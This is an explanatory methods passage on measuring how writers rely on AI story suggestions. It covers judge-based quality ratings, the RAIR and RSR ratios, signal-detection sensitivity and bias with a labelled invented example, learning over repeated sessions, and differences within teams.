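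However, asking people for a first answer changes the task. Many people ask an AI for ideas because they have none, and someone who has already written a line may be reluctant to give it up. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate acceptance without a first answer, by comparing people who receive advice with people who don't. Suppose 50% of an unaided group choose the best ending from a list, and 70% do so when an agent recommends it. The recommendation has raised the share by 20 points out of a possible 50, an acceptance rate of 40%. This method interferes less with the work, but it gives rates only for groups, so it can't show which individuals rely too much on the agent.

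The software should log the original line, the AI's suggestion, the writer's decision, any later changes and the final line. Yin and colleagues' text editor is a useful model because each suggested rewording has buttons to accept or reject it. Its margin comments would be harder to score because their only button deletes them, and a writer might delete a comment after following its advice or without reading it. Like other contribution logs, this one would not capture ideas that a suggestion inspired but that share none of its words.

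Participants need a reason to care about the result. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. Someone who earns a flat fee for filling gaps in a stranger's story may accept any line to finish sooner. Researchers would do better to recruit fiction writers and offer to publish the best stories.

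### Judging quality without a right answer

A detective story has no correct answer to score it against, so the experiment needs judges. Researchers often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982. *Leveraging Co-Creative AI for Storytelling and Idea Generation* (Bouter, 2025) summarises its rules. Judges need experience in the field, though they don't have to produce creative work themselves. They work independently, see the products in random order, and compare them with one another rather than with an absolute standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, separately from creativity.

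In the detective-story experiment, judges would rate the participant's first line, the agent's suggestion and the final line, reading each in the context of the story. They shouldn't know who wrote which line or which version of the agent the participant used.

Bouter's thesis shows how much judges can disagree. A literature graduate, a linguistics graduate and a theatre professional ranked 66 story endings from the experiment with the dissenting AI. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two graduates was 0.58, so they agreed on which of two endings was more creative in 79% of pairs. Their correlations with the theatre professional were 0.34 and 0.37, which correspond to agreement on 67% and 69% of pairs. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

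Bouter calls the overall agreement strong because Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking, was 0.74. But three judges who ranked the endings at random would have an average W of about 0.33, so 0.74 is less impressive than it seems. It corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.61 between pairs of judges, and Spearman correlations tend to be higher than tau. Combining the rankings cancels out some of the judges' differences, and the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the combined ranking. This is good enough to compare groups of endings, but one judge's view of one ending is much less reliable.

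The judges also found it hard to ignore technical quality when they ranked creativity. Bouter asked them about this afterwards but did not have them rate technical quality separately, so we can't tell how much it affected the rankings.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's correct advice when their own first answer was wrong, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

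RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = cases in which the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Someone who always knew when to switch would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer, because these don't show which of the two the person relied on.

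The judges' blind ratings of each suggestion and the writer's own line can take the place of the right answer. RAIR is then the proportion of better suggestions that the writer adopted, and RSR is the proportion of worse suggestions for which the writer kept their own line. Cases where the judges see little difference between the two lines count towards neither ratio.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why it is important to report both ratios. Their analysis covers 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. When the AI gave only its verdict, RSR was 72%, and the researchers conclude that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But RAIR was only 30%, which means people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They seldom changed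 their minds, and there is little sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was higher, at 39%, and their RSR was about the same, at 69%. Their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for the people who saw only the verdict, so a questionnaire would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

A design can also raise one ratio while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise.

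### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, users receive 100 suggestions from a plain agent and 100 from a human-like one. In each set, the judges consider 60 better than what the user had written (good) and 40 worse (poor).

| Invented results | Plain agent | Human-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Poor suggestions accepted | 14 of 40 (35%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
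| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| RSR | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 68 | 67 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.07 | −0.64 |

Users of the human-like agent accepted nine more good suggestions than users of the other agent, but also ten more poor ones, so the two groups made almost the same number of right decisions. A study that reported only accuracy, the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, would miss this effect of the human-like cues.

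Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell good suggestions from poor ones (sensitivity) from their general readiness to accept suggestions (bias). It assumes that good suggestions make a better impression than poor ones on average, but that the impressions overlap, and that the user accepts any suggestion whose impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, the same *d′* that Carter and colleagues used, is the distance between the average impressions of good and poor suggestions. Bias, *c*, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages, so a negative *c* means the user leans towards accepting.

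If *H* is the proportion of good suggestions accepted and *F* is the proportion of poor ones accepted, then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below the middle.

For the plain agent, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.35) is −0.385. Sensitivity is therefore 0.524 + 0.385 = 0.91, and bias is −½ (0.524 − 0.385) = −0.07. For the human-like agent, *z*(0.85) is 1.036 and *z*(0.60) is 0.253, so sensitivity is 0.78 and bias is −0.64.

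Sensitivity was slightly lower with the human-like agent, but the threshold changed more, falling by more than half a standard deviation. The cues mainly made users more willing to accept suggestions, both good and poor.

The small difference in sensitivity, 0.13, could easily be due to chance. If all 200 decisions were independent, its 95% margin of error would be about 0.76. The margin for the change in bias would be about 0.38, so there would be good evidence that the threshold had fallen. Reducing the margin for sensitivity to 0.25 would take roughly 900 decisions per agent, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

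Whether the lower threshold is a problem depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work for errors, based on how common errors are, the benefit of each right decision and the harm of each wrong one. The paper counts correcting an error as a hit, but here a hit is accepting a good suggestion, so the sign of *c* is reversed.

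If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the formula gives a best *c* of ln(40/60)/*d′* in the example, which is −0.45 for the plain agent and −0.52 for the human-like one. Users should lean towards accepting suggestions because most of them are good. Compared with these values, the plain agent's users were too strict and the human-like agent's users were slightly too lenient.

If accepting a poor suggestion is twice as harmful as missing a good one, the best *c* becomes positive for both agents, at 0.32 and 0.37. Users should then lean towards rejecting suggestions, and those with the human-like agent accept them far too readily. The harm depends on the work, since a dull adjective in a first draft is easy to remove, but a clue that contradicts the solution could ruin a published mystery novel.

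*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a partly parallel experiment, in which explaining the AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The improvement is therefore not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. When most advice is right, people can make more right decisions by accepting more of it.

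### Disputed quality and partial use

Judges won't agree about every suggestion, so one option is to calculate *d′* only from the suggestions they agree on and analyse the others separately. If users accept 40% of the disputed suggestions from a plain agent but 60% from a human-like one, the human-like cues have influenced their choices, though we can't say that the choices got worse.

Researchers could also ask each writer, some weeks later, to choose between their own line and the agent's, shown without labels. A writer who had accepted the agent's line but now prefers their own either made a poor choice by their own standards or has changed their mind. Some writers would recognise their own lines, but Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment suggests that many would not. This method especially suits personal work, where the author's intention matters more than what strangers like.

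It would be useful to score faults separately when they aren't a matter of taste. Judges who disagree about whether a crime story's twist is good, for example, may still agree that the clues don't support it. The writer might miss this fault because they love the twist, which an AI suggested. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which is about personal and moral advice, cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion could similarly make people examine its reasoning less closely.

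Writers also use parts of suggestions. If an agent suggests that a jealous gardener poisoned the tea, a writer might keep the poison but make the victim's sister the murderer. Researchers could record separately whether the writer kept the culprit, the motive and the method, and have judges rate the new version as a whole.

Suppose the judges give the writer's first version 4 out of 10, the agent's suggestion 5 and the combined version 8. The closest case in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme is a wrong first answer followed by wrong advice and a right final answer. They exclude such cases from both ratios because they consider them collaboration, not reliance. Raees and Papangelis show that the terms are unsettled, since other researchers would classify the same outcome as appropriate reliance or as "beneficial under-reliance". In creative work, this outcome may be the best one, so a study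 should also report how much the work improved from the first version to the final one, whatever the writer accepted.

### Changes over repeated sessions

Raees and Papangelis note that most studies use fixed measures of reliance and that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues use an experiment with 100 people to argue that human learning helps explain whether people rely on AI appropriately. A writer who uses an agent for months has much more time to learn than a participant in a one-hour study.

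Researchers could calculate *d′* and *c* for each session to see how users' judgments change over time. If users of a human-like agent start with a low threshold for accepting suggestions (*c*), and it rises to the level of plain-agent users by the fifth session, the initial effect may have been due to novelty. If their *d′* rises, they are getting better at spotting poor suggestions. The researchers could also make the agent's suggestions worse halfway through and measure how long users take to become more selective. This would test whether trust in a human-like agent falls more slowly, as de Visser and colleagues found with other kinds of advice.

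Writers may also improve over the sessions. A suggestion that was better than a writer's own line in the first week may be worse than what they would write in the tenth, so judges need to keep rating the writers' first versions. Otherwise, a writer who rejects more suggestions because they have become more skilled will seem to have lost trust in the agent.

A single session may also contain too few suggestions for the formulas to work. If a writer accepts all six good suggestions, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of good suggestions, which gives 6.5/7, or 0.93. The result is still rough with so few suggestions, so it is better to combine data from several sessions or writers.

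### Team members who trust differently

Averages can hide large differences within a team. Suppose two screenwriters share an agent. One accepts 90% of its good suggestions and 80% of its poor ones, giving a *c* of −1.06. The other accepts 50% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones, giving a *c* of 0.64. On average, they accept 70% of the good suggestions and 45% of the poor ones, which gives a *c* of −0.20. The team seems only slightly inclined to accept suggestions, although one member accepts most of them, good or poor, and the other rejects half the good ones.

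Each member should record a private decision on the agent's suggestion before the team discusses it. Comparing these decisions with the team's final one would show whether discussion helps. A sceptical member may point out faults that a trusting one missed, but may also talk the team out of good ideas, or give way to a colleague who is more senior or more enthusiastic about the agent.

The researchers should assign whole teams to the plain or the human-like agent, because teammates who used different versions would influence one another's decisions. Teammates also influence each other when they use the same version, so 20 teams of three provide less information than 60 people working alone. Recording who has the final say would also be useful. If that person is the most trusting member, the team may accept many poor suggestions even when its average trust matches the agent's quality.
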